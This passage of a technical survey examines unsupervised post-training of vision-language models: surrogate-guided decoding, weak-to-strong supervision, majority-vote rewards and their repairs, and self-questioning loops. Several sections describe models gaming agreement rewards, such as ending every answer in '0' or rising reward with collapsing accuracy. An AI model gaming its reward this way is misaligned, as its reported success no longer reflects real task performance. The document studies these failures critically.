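The loss may strengthen the effect. Suppose an untrained surrogate assigns a log-probability of −60 to a 60-token merged answer and −20 to a 20-token plain answer. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at −log σ(−4) = 4.02. Ordinary DPO would start at 0.69 for any pair, because the reference model cancels the difference. Without a reference, training gives the most weight to pairs whose preferred answer is much longer. The surrogate probably learns, among other things, not to end an answer where the plain one ended.

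The MM-Vet results fit this suspicion. The 7B model improved most in generating text (19.7 to 34.5) and in knowledge (17.7 to 30.7), and a much smaller model is an unlikely source of knowledge. In mathematics, where extra description doesn't help, the score stayed at 7.7. The score for reading text did rise from 21.9 to 31.2, but SeVa had already reached 29.9.

Length can't explain the gain on POPE's yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't easily explain why the captions mention fewer absent objects. But the researchers don't report how long the captions are or how many real objects they mention, so the guided model may be naming fewer objects overall.

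### How altered images can supply both good and bad answers

SeVa uses answers about altered images as rejected examples and TITA uses them as preferred ones, yet both methods raise scores. The two are compatible because SeVa uses one altered copy per pair, which is usually worse than the clean image, while TITA combines several, which together may reveal more than the clean image does. For example, a crop enlarges part of the scene, and higher contrast can make faint lettering readable.

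Suppose the model mentions a detail 60% of the time when it sees the clean picture and 40% of the time when it sees an altered copy. If the answers for five altered copies were independent, at least one would include the detail 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A merged answer that keeps everything from all five would then include the detail more often than the clean answer, even though each of the five is less likely to include it.

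The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. A false detail that appears in 5% of answers would appear in at least one of five answers 23% of the time. Keeping only details that several answers share would remove many of these errors, but the instruction in the prompt is to write a comprehensive answer, not to look for agreement. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is optimistic. If the model mistakes a kite for a bird in every copy, the merged answer will repeat the error and the surrogate will learn to prefer it.

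TITA's ablation supports both orderings. Preferring the answer about the clean image to an answer about a high-contrast copy, as in SeVa, raised the MM-Vet score by 3.1 points. Preferring merged answers raised it by up to 8.6 points, and the gain grew as the number of merged answers rose from one to six. TITA describes these experiments as training LLaVA itself with DPO, but the largest gain is the same as the one reported for guided decoding, so it is unclear which of the two the ablation measured.

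### When the models divide words differently

Multiplying probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary, but models often split text differently. One tokenizer may treat "soccer" as a single token where another uses "soc" and "cer". TITA takes the small model's most likely tokens, turns them into text, splits that text with the large model's tokenizer, and carries the probabilities over to the resulting tokens. The paper doesn't explain what happens to tokens outside this list. If they receive a probability of zero, the large model can never generate them.

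Changing tokenizers also distorts the probabilities. Hayase and colleagues give the example of OLMo2-1B, a text model whose tokenizer normally treats " world" as one token. The model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", because the tokenizer never split the word there during training. A surrogate has the same problem whenever the large model's output so far ends partway through one of the surrogate's usual tokens.

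They solve this by converting both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. For each possible byte, a program adds up the probabilities of all the valid token sequences that lead to it. This is almost exact, but generating text byte by byte is slower. *When to Ensemble* (2025) keeps the tokens and combines models only at positions where the two tokenizers don't conflict. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) converts both models to the largest vocabulary they have in common.

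Hayase and colleagues used the byte method to steer Llama-3.1-8B with the difference between a tuned and an untuned OLMo2-1B. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the large model scored 55.3% alone, the tuned small model 51.9%, and the combination 76.6%. A weaker model can therefore substantially improve a stronger one, even when the two use different tokenizers.

### When a weaker model can help a stronger one

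Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked this question at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people would have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

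A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the weak labels were as useful as correct ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the usual figure was only about 10%. This is discouraging for alignment, because reward models have to make such predictions.

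Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to what the strong model has already learned. In their account, the weak model's labels mostly indicate which task to do, and the strong model can then do it better than the weak one. But when the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the model began to copy the weak one's mistakes.

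Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on labels from a weaker network that was 66.9% accurate. The stronger network reached 74.7% accuracy, still well below the 80.4% it achieved when trained on correct labels.

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary image classifiers to supervise CLIP on six kinds of picture, such as photographs, sketches and infographics. The method learns one typical vector for each category and assigns each picture to the category with the closest vector. Its average accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 61.1% for the best alternative. The weak classifiers averaged 58.5% and CLIP trained on correct labels averaged 66.5%, so the method recovered about 78% of the gap between them. On infographics, it scored 46.1%,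 compared with 31.7% for the weak model.

However, each category's vector starts as CLIP's own encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", so CLIP can already classify pictures with these vectors before any training. The researchers don't report how well it does so, so it is unclear how much the weak supervisor added. Plain training on the weak labels averaged 57.7%, slightly worse than the weak models themselves.

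In TITA, TinyLLaVA learns its preferences from answers that the large model generated, whereas the weak models in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned from correct labels. TinyLLaVA can help by making the large model's occasional good behaviour more consistent, or by detecting something the large model missed. The large model also keeps its own probabilities, which can outweigh the small model's, much as the confidence term let GPT-4's predictions override its labels.

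That protection fails when the small model is confidently wrong and the large one is unsure. Suppose a sign reads 35, and the large model gives "35" a probability of 0.5 and "85" a probability of 0.4. If the small model gives them 0.2 and 0.7, the products at λ = 0.6 are 0.19 and 0.32, so the output changes from the correct "35" to "85". Small print, counts and rare objects are probably most at risk, because both models are likely to do poorly on them.

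These differences between subjects may be large, and a single λ can't adjust for them. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained text-only judges with 400 million parameters on preference data. Such a judge scored about the same as a 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning (91.2% vs. 90.6%) but well below it on open conversation (78.8% vs. 89.7%). Pan's judges also had an easier task than TinyLLaVA, because they saw two finished answers side by side, while TinyLLaVA has to rate the next token.

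## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers: MM-UPT and its repairs

TITA merges several answers to one question and keeps almost everything they contain. When a question has a single short answer, such as the size of an angle, a simpler method is to treat the most common answer as correct. MM-UPT (multi-modal unsupervised post-training) uses this vote as a training reward.

### A vote in place of an answer key

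*Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the GRPO algorithm and changed only the source of the rewards.

1. The model receives an image and a question and writes G responses, each with its own reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program extracts the final answers ŷ₁ to ŷ_G and takes the most frequent one, y\*, as the pseudo-label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches y\* and 0 if it does not.
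4. GRPO updates the model using these rewards.

In symbols,

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y^*]$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The vote requires answers that a program can compare, so nearly all the experiments use mathematics. Wei and colleagues hid the answers in three existing datasets: Geometry3K (2,100 questions), GeoQA (8,000) and MMR1 (7,000 questions about geometry and charts). People had still selected the images and most of the questions. Later systems apply the same vote to medical questions and to questions the model writes itself.

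| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 43.8 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 49.5 |
| Voting, Geometry3K | 27.3 | 42.5 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 51.2 |
| Voting, GeoQA | 27.1 | 43.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 | 52.0 |
| Voting, MMR1 | 26.2 | 44.9 | 72.9 | 68.7 | 53.2 |
| True answers, MMR1 | 29.0 | 45.0 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 53.2 |

On MMR1, voting did as well on average as GRPO with the true answers. It did slightly better on GeoQA (52.0 against 51.7) and worse on Geometry3K (51.2 against 53.2). Most of the improvement was on MathVista and We-Math. The score on MathVerse, which was built to test whether a model reads the diagram, rose by one point at most and fell slightly with two of the three datasets.

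Reinforcement learning matters as much as the vote. When Wei and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on MMR1 to make the model imitate its own majority responses, its average score rose by only 0.5 points. GRPO, by contrast, also makes minority answers less likely and repeats the vote as the model changes.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MM-UPT gained only 0.3 to 0.7 points with the same three datasets and four benchmarks. Their untrained model scored 67.7 on We-Math, almost five points above the starting score in the original paper. Some of the original gain may therefore depend on the test prompts and the method used to extract the model's answers.

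### Ten answers to one question

Suppose the model answers a geometry question ten times. Five responses give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and one gives a different wrong answer. Majority voting gives each of the first five responses an advantage of 1 and each of the other five an advantage of −1. The four right responses get the same penalty as the tenth, although the right answer lost by only one vote.

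A frequency reward keeps information that the vote discards by rewarding each response with the share of the group that agrees with it, here 0.5, 0.4 or 0.1. These rewards have a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.117. A right response has an advantage of −0.17, only slightly below average, and most of the penalty falls on the stray answer.

A judge can then multiply each reward by a factor that depends on how good the response looks. Suppose it multiplies correct responses by 1.2 and all others by 0.8.

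| Reward | Wrong answer (5 responses) | Right answer (4 responses) | Stray answer (1 response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 → advantage +1.00 | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −1.00 |
| Frequency | 0.50 → +0.69 | 0.40 → −0.17 | 0.10 → −2.74 |
| Frequency × judge | 0.40 → 0.00 | 0.48 → +0.71 | 0.08 → −2.83 |

Training favours the right answer over the wrong one only in the last row. The wrong answer leads by five votes to four, so the judge's factor for right responses must be more than 1.25 times its factor for wrong ones. A ratio between about 1.08 and 1.25 gives the right answer a positive advantage, but the wrong answer's advantage is still larger. If the judge also gives wrong responses the higher factor, reweighting increases the wrong answer's lead.

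Frequency rewards alone can't help a less common answer overtake the most common one, because the most common answer always earns the highest reward. When a group contains only two different answers, frequency rewards have the same effect as majority voting under standard GRPO. If six responses give the same wrong answer and four give the right one, the frequency rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, while majority voting would assign 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation produces identical advantages in both cases.

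### How often the vote is wrong

Wei and colleagues use a question with two possible answers to explain why the method works. If each response is right with probability 0.7, a majority of ten is right about 85% of the time, but at 0.3 this falls to about 5%. Majority voting can succeed at lower accuracy on real mathematics questions, because wrong answers often differ from one another. Four right responses out of ten would win easily if the other six were all different.

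The MM-UPT paper tests the unfavourable case by training the model on ThinkLite-11K, a set of problems chosen because the model rarely solves them. The model's average score across four benchmarks fell from 49.5 to 44.1, with a drop on each. The paper therefore recommends training with labelled data first and using MM-UPT only as a later refinement.

But voting can also work when the most frequent answer is usually wrong. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per question on a batch from Geometry3K and found that, before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most frequent answer was right only 36.3% of the time. Training on that dataset still improved the model in their experiments and in those of Wei and colleagues, so reliable majority answers can't fully explain why voting works.

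One reason is that a wrong pseudo-label doesn't make every reward wrong. If three of eight responses share one wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, the vote mistakenly rewards three responses and correctly rejects five. An answer key would give all eight a reward of 0, and GRPO would learn nothing from the question.

Training on one problem can also help with another. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, showed this in a text-only experiment that rewarded confidence instead of agreement. They trained a small model separately on six problems for which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Answers to two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) aims to explain when such rewards can replace checked answers. It also warns that gains in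 this kind of training sometimes come from spurious rewards or from test questions that leaked into the training data.

### Collapse

The vote measures agreement, and a model can agree with itself more without becoming more accurate. He and colleagues put this in a formula. If p is the probability of the current majority answer, optimizing fully for one vote changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

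where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, repeated rounds give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Their theorem says that p approaches 1 if the initial majority answer stays in the lead and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result. Neither proof depends on whether the answer is right.

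The most extreme failures come from text-only models. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with a voting reward at first worked about as well as training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of responses, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a separate test, they trained the model on each of 25 problems individually, using a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's default answer was correct in only three cases. In the other 22, it made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

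*Co-rewarding* (2025), also text-only, describes a model that reasons correctly through a problem and then writes "0" as its final answer. If every response ends in "0", they all agree and earn the maximum reward on any question. The model's outputs became shorter and its accuracy fell close to zero. Later work credits *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) with showing that prolonged training on voted answers can leave a model giving the same answer to every problem.

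How soon this happens depends on what the model had already learned. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several text-only models on 1,024 problems with a majority-vote reward. Only the models specialized in mathematics improved. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily, then collapsed toward a single output after 500 steps. A Llama model that gained nothing from the majority-vote reward did benefit from it after supervised training on written-out reasoning, and benefited more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This supports Wei and colleagues' advice to begin with labelled data.

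Vision-language models have so far shown milder symptoms. In Wei and colleagues' run on MMR1, reward and accuracy both rose while the variety of answers fell. Wu and colleagues saw variety fall sharply under voting on the same dataset. None of these image experiments ended with the model giving the same answer to every question, though they don't rule that out for longer training.

### A direction that all problems share

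In experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward consistently rose without real improvement. The theorem about single problems does not explain why the number of problems should matter. It also implies that the model will settle on the answer it initially favoured for each problem, so different problems should keep different answers.

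*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) proposed an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect its answers to all problems at once, for example by making it generally prefer "0" or short answers. Training updates these shared parameters at every step, but it updates a parameter that matters for just one of N problems only when that problem comes up.

Ding's mathematical model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. Let z_i be the log-odds of + on problem i, so that z_i = 0 means the model is undecided. On average, training changes it at the rate

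$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, F is the average push from the vote, and ⟨F⟩ is the mean of that push over all problems. With three responses per vote, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +. The push is zero at p = 0.5 and otherwise favours whichever answer is ahead.

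If half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. Random sampling soon tips the balance slightly, say toward +. Problems that lean toward + then push a little harder and the others a little less, so the imbalance grows. This continues as long as the problems are uncertain, which for three responses means that p is between 0.21 and 0.79. Once problems become more certain, they counteract the common push.

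The outcome is therefore a race. Each problem takes a time proportional to N to make up its mind, while the imbalance grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. More problems give the imbalance more time. The critical number is approximately

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the initial confidence measured in log-odds, and F\* is the push at the edge of the undecided range. In one simulated setting N_c was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem had ended up with the same answer.

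Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the answer, which removes the shared direction. This version never collapsed. Adding a shared bias back made it collapse, and more often as the bias grew stronger. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network.

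Predicting collapse worked less well. Measurements of the untrained network predicted the usual outcome in 71% of conditions, no better than always predicting collapse. In one condition where the theory predicted no collapse, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for giving both answers equally often stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule that kept the answers balanced. Ding did not test images or a pretrained language model, so it is still unknown whether a shared direction also causes collapse in vision-language models.

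### A frozen copy of the model as judge

Wu and colleagues published a repair for MM-UPT in March 2026. It replaces the vote with frequency rewards and adds a judge, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it doesn't change as the model trains. The judge is given the image, the question and one response, and returns a score s between 0 and 1. Half of the score depends on whether the answer seems correct, 30% on the reasoning and 20% on the use of the image.

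The score affects the reward only through a bounded factor:

$$R = \hat p(a)\,g(s), \qquad g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

Here p̂(a) is the share of responses that give answer a, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Responses in the wrong format also lose 0.5. Using the judge's score alone as the reward made training unstable and the responses longer.

The factor must stay between 0.8 and 1.2, but with the published settings it ranges only from 0.94, for a score of 0, to 1.03, for a score of 1. The judge can therefore favour one response over another by at most 10%. In the example with ten answers, a perfect judge would raise the right answer's advantage from −0.17 to 0.04, but the wrong answer's would still be 0.55. Wu and colleagues sample eight responses per question, where the narrowest possible lead is four votes to three, or 33%, so their judge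 as printed can only break ties.

It nevertheless improved every model tested. The table gives scores on MathVision and on DynaMath, which varies the details of each problem to see whether the model can still solve it.

| Model | MathVision: untrained | Voting | Frozen judge | DynaMath: untrained | Voting | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
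| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.5 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.8 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 38.9 |

Voting hurt both the weakest model and the strongest. It probably hurt Qwen2-VL-2B because the model's majority answers were too often wrong. That explanation fits Qwen3-VL-8B less well, and that model's scores on MathVision barely changed. The test version has 304 problems, so the drop from 53.0 to 51.7 is about four problems, and the rise from 53.0 to 53.5 is one or two. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the corresponding scores mean about 39, 29 and 50 problems solved.

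Training on the same questions with true answers gives a standard for comparison. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's averages over five mathematics and logic benchmarks, on which it scored 34.6 before training:

| Training data | Voting | Frozen judge | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 35.4 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| GeoQA | 36.0 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| MMR1 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

Voting achieved between a quarter and a half of the gain from true answers, a worse result than in Wei and colleagues' own comparison. The frozen judge achieved at least three quarters of that gain and slightly exceeded it on Geometry3K. Scoring every response made training take 1.4 times as long as GRPO with an answer key.

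Combining frequency rewards with the judge's scores works better than using either alone. On MathVision, the model scored 25.0 without training, 25.2 with frequency rewards alone, 27.3 with the judge's scores alone, 27.5 with voting, and 30.1 with frequency and judge together. The gain of almost five points over frequency alone is surprising because the judge is so weak. One possible reason is that responses with the same final answer have the same frequency, so only the judge's score separates them, and it can favour better reasoning. The runs may also have used sharper settings than the published ones.

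A last change to the calculation of advantages raised the score to 30.9. In place of the usual GRPO formula, Wu and colleagues compute

$$A_k = R_k - \log\sum_j e^{R_j}$$

and argue that this teaches the model to spread its probability over several good responses. The derivation doesn't establish that. A_k is the logarithm of a target probability, and the way to maximize its average is to put all the probability on the single response with the highest reward. The gain of 0.8 points amounts to two or three problems.

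Another measurement suggests that training made the model more consistent without expanding the range of problems it could solve. Given ten attempts per problem, the untrained model found the right answer at least once for 57% of problems, averaged across MathVision and DynaMath. After training, the share was 54% with the frozen judge, 53% with true answers and 48% with voting. All three methods improved single-attempt accuracy but lowered this share, as one would expect from training that mostly sharpens the model's existing preferences.

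### CSRS: restarting answers midway

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues published CSRS (continuous softened retracing resampling), which tests, without a judge, whether the model reaches the same answer when it redoes part of its reasoning.

1. The model writes n responses to a question.
2. A program cuts each response off partway through, at what the paper calls an anchor point.
3. The model finishes each shortened response m times, looking at a copy of the image with random noise added.
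4. The program counts the answers from all (m + 1)n responses and rewards the original n.

The softened frequency reward for an answer a is

$$R(a) = f_{\text{all}}\Big[1 + \gamma\tanh\Big(\beta\Big(\frac{f_{\text{new}}}{f_{\text{all}}} - 1\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

where f_all is the answer's share of all responses and f_new its share of the restarted ones. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The function tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.2 the adjustment is at most 20% either way. The setting β = 5 makes it react quickly to small differences. An answer that becomes more common after the restarts gets a bonus.

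Suppose the model restarts each of the ten responses from the earlier example twice, and the 20 new endings give nine right answers, nine wrong ones and two stray ones. The right answer now has 13 of 30 votes and the wrong one 14. Because the right answer's share rose after the restarts, its reward goes up from 0.433 to 0.450, while the wrong answer's reward goes down from 0.467 to 0.450. Both answers now have the same advantage, about 0.33.

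This depends on the model repeating right answers after a restart more often than wrong ones. That is plausible when the error is an arithmetic slip late in the response. But a model usually reads the diagram early, and if it misread a length before the cut, every new ending is based on that mistake. Step 3 also counts answers about noisy images in the vote, whereas SeVa treats such answers as the worse ones.

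Yu and colleagues also explain why softer rewards should delay collapse. In their analysis, each round multiplies the odds of a common answer over a rarer one by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards and β is now the penalty strength. In the example of five votes to four, Δr is 1 under voting but only 0.1 under frequency rewards. However, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels much of the benefit. The advantages of the wrong and right answers differ by 2.0 under voting and by 0.86 under frequency rewards, so the imbalance still grows in the same direction, and a little less than half as fast instead of a tenth as fast.

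On the same four benchmarks as MM-UPT, CSRS raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 50.9 to between 53.1 and 53.4, compared with 51.2 to 51.6 for voting. These gains are sensitive to the settings. On what appears to be MathVerse, the model scored 46.0 with γ at 0.2 but 43.8 with γ at 0.35, below the untrained model's 44.2. On MathVista, several other choices of cutting point or number of restarts left the score near or below its starting level. The published settings are the ones that scored best on benchmarks also used in the main results, which probably makes CSRS look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

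### When the vote and the judge share an error

None of these repairs uses evidence from outside the model. The frozen judge is an earlier version of the same model, and it misreads many of the same diagrams.

In an example Wu and colleagues give from Geometry3K, a square has sides of 9 feet, and the corners of a smaller square inside it divide each side into lengths of 3 and 6 feet. Each side of the inner square is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 6 feet, so the inner square's area is 3² + 6² = 45 square feet. The model subtracted 3 from 9, took the inner side to be 6 feet and answered 36. Most of its responses gave 36, and the judge also gave that answer a fairly high score. After training, the model still answered 36.

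Their measurements suggest that such cases are common. On the batch from Geometry3K, the judge's favourite answer matched the most frequent one for 41.2% of the questions before training and 73.8% after. The most frequent answer was right for 36.3% of the questions before and 48.6% after, so agreement grew much faster than accuracy. After training, therefore, the vote and the judge agreed on a wrong answer for at least a quarter of the questions (73.8 − 48.6 = 25.2%). On these questions the judge no longer corrects the vote, and further training will strengthen the error, although Wu and colleagues read the growing agreement as a sign that the two signals support each other. They acknowledge that a frozen judge limits how far the model can improve, and leave open when to update it.

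Outside evidence can overturn such an agreement. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the majority was wrong more often on harder mathematics problems. In their text-only method, a language model turns each response's calculations into a short program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes. If a confirmed response counted as three votes, an answer losing five to four would win six to five once one of its responses was confirmed. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8%. On the easier MATH-500, the gain was 1.6 points.

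Running the calculation catches only some of the errors a model can make on questions about images. A program that recomputed the model's arithmetic for the inner square would confirm that 6² is 36, but it would not check whether the side length is 6.

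## Models that write their own questions: RISE

MM-UPT and its repairs don't need answer keys, but people still wrote most of their questions. In other systems, the model writes the questions too. One copy of a vision-language model, the questioner, writes a question about an unlabelled image, and a second copy, the solver, tries to answer it. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that this loop tends to accumulate bad questions, and they added several controls to prevent it.

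### One image through the loop

Suppose the image shows a bus at a stop.

1. The questioner writes "How many windows are on this side of the bus?" and names the skill the question tests, here mathematics and counting.
2. The solver answers ten times, reasoning step by step. Five answers are 7, three are 8 and two are 6.
3. A program computes c, the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Here c = 0.5.
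4. The solver's weights, given a different prompt, act as a supervisor. The supervisor judges whether the image alone can settle the question and whether the question fits the named skill.
5. GRPO trains the questioner with a reward based on c, the supervisor's verdict and how rare the skill has been lately.
6. After five such updates, the questioner writes a fresh set of questions. As in MM-UPT, the majority answer serves as the pseudo-label. A program discards questions that fail a set of filters.
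7. GRPO trains the solver for five updates on the remaining questions and their pseudo-labels.

The cycle then starts again with the updated solver. Twelve cycles give each role 60 updates and take about 48 hours on eight GPUs.

### Half-solved questions and good guesses

The difficulty score of a question is

$$d = \min(c,\;1-c)$$

If all ten answers agree, c is 1 and the score is 0. The score is 0.1 at c = 0.9, peaks at 0.5 when c = 0.5, and falls back to 0.1 when all ten answers differ. If the most common answer is right, a score of 0.5 means the solver is correct half the time. Such questions suit GRPO because the solver's answers earn different rewards.

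But c measures agreement, and half of the solver's answers can agree even when the picture doesn't contain the answer. If the question is how much the bus weighs, five of the ten answers might be 12 tonnes and the rest scattered, which earns the full 0.5. If the question is a yes-or-no one about what the driver is thinking, the solver may answer at random. The more common answer then appears 6.2 times out of ten on average, for a mean score of 0.38. A sensible question that the solver gets right seven times out of ten earns only 0.3. The formula does penalize questions so strange that every answer is different, but it can't distinguish a hard question from one that the solver can only answer with a plausible guess.

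### The controls in RISE

RISE gives a correctly formatted question the reward

$$r = d + 0.2\,v + 0.2\,b$$

where v is 1 if the supervisor accepts the question and 0 if not, and b is a bonus for neglected skills. A badly formatted question gets −1. Leaving out the bonus, four invented questions about the bus would score as follows:

| Question | Ten answers | d | 0.2v | Reward | Used to train the solver? |
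|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bus? | All agree | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No, too easy |
| How many windows are on this side? | Five agree | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Yes, if the supervisor accepts the answer |
| How much does the bus weigh? | Five agree | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No, invalid |
| How many people has it carried? | All differ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | No, invalid |

The invalid question about weight still scores higher than the valid one about colour. The supervisor's verdict would need a weight above 0.5 for every valid question to score higher than every invalid one. The filters before solver training are stricter. A question must have c between 0.3 and 0.8, and the supervisor must accept the question as valid and, in a separate check, the majority answer as correct. The lower limit is lenient, since at c = 0.3 only three of ten answers agree with the pseudo-label.

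The skill bonus counts recent questions in six categories: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, reasoning about particular objects, logical reasoning, mathematics and counting, and science and technology. If n_k is the count for skill k and n̄ is the average over the six, the bonus is

$$b = \max\Big(\frac{\bar n - n_k}{\bar n},\,0\Big)$$

If the categories average 100 questions each, a category with 40 has a bonus of 0.6, which adds 0.12 to the reward, and a category with 300 gets no bonus. To keep the questioner from submitting counting questions under other categories, the supervisor's instructions for those categories exclude questions that depend mainly on counting or estimating. The program also draws roughly equal numbers of questions from each category for the solver's training set.

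Finally, RISE switches between training the questioner and the solver more often. Earlier systems trained the questioner for a long phase, often against a fixed solver, and then trained the solver. RISE splits a phase of 20 updates into four phases of five, so each role adapts to a more recent version of the other.

### Results, and a run that collapsed

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over seven benchmarks, weighted by number of questions, rose from 48.17 to 52.26. The unweighted average rose by about the same amount, from 51.5 to 55.7. The model improved on every benchmark, and about three quarters of the gain in the weighted average came in the first 20 updates. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 53.38 to 57.37, with its largest gain on MathVision (27.3 to 36.1).

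Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with some of the controls removed:

| Training | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long phases, no supervisor, no skill bonus | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Short phases, no supervisor, no skill bonus | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Long phases, supervisor, no skill bonus | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |
| Short phases, supervisor, no skill bonus | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
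| RISE | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

Short phases help when a supervisor is present but seriously harm the model without one. The run without a supervisor ended more than three points below the untrained model. Its score on MMMU, which measures college-level knowledge, fell from 52.5 to 41.2 between updates 40 and 60, although its score on charts stayed slightly above the starting level. The average had hardly moved before update 40, so benchmark scores gave little warning of the drop.

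The questions had started getting worse earlier. Without a supervisor, the share that were valid and had a correct pseudo-label fell steadily to below 10%. The questions also became less varied. Most of the examples that Xu and colleagues show from uncontrolled training ask for estimates of quantities or physical measurements that can't be determined from a single image. This is what one would expect from the difficulty score, because estimates easily vary from one answer to the next. Training on arbitrary labels for such questions may also make the solver's answers to sensible questions less reliable, and agreement among its answers would then be an even poorer guide for the questioner.

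The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because each setting has only one reported score. The skill bonus adds about half a point at the end. Switching roles after every update gave a faster start than switching after every five (50.94 after 20 updates, without the bonus) but no further progress. Xu and colleagues suggest that the questioner was targeting temporary weaknesses in a solver that kept changing.

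Qwen3-VL-8B did not collapse without the supervisor. It finished at 56.19, about 1.2 points below full RISE, and around 30% of its late questions were still valid with correct answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the stronger starting model. That is plausible, but the Qwen3-VL run also kept the skill bonus, while the Qwen2.5-VL run that collapsed had neither the bonus nor the supervisor. The bonus may have slowed the drift toward estimation, although with no supervisor the questioner could have earned it by labeling another counting question as a rare skill.

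### What the supervisor can know

Using the solver as supervisor avoids the need for another model. Xu and colleagues did not give this role to the questioner because it would then be grading its own questions. But the questioner and solver began as the same model, so the supervisor is hardly independent of either.

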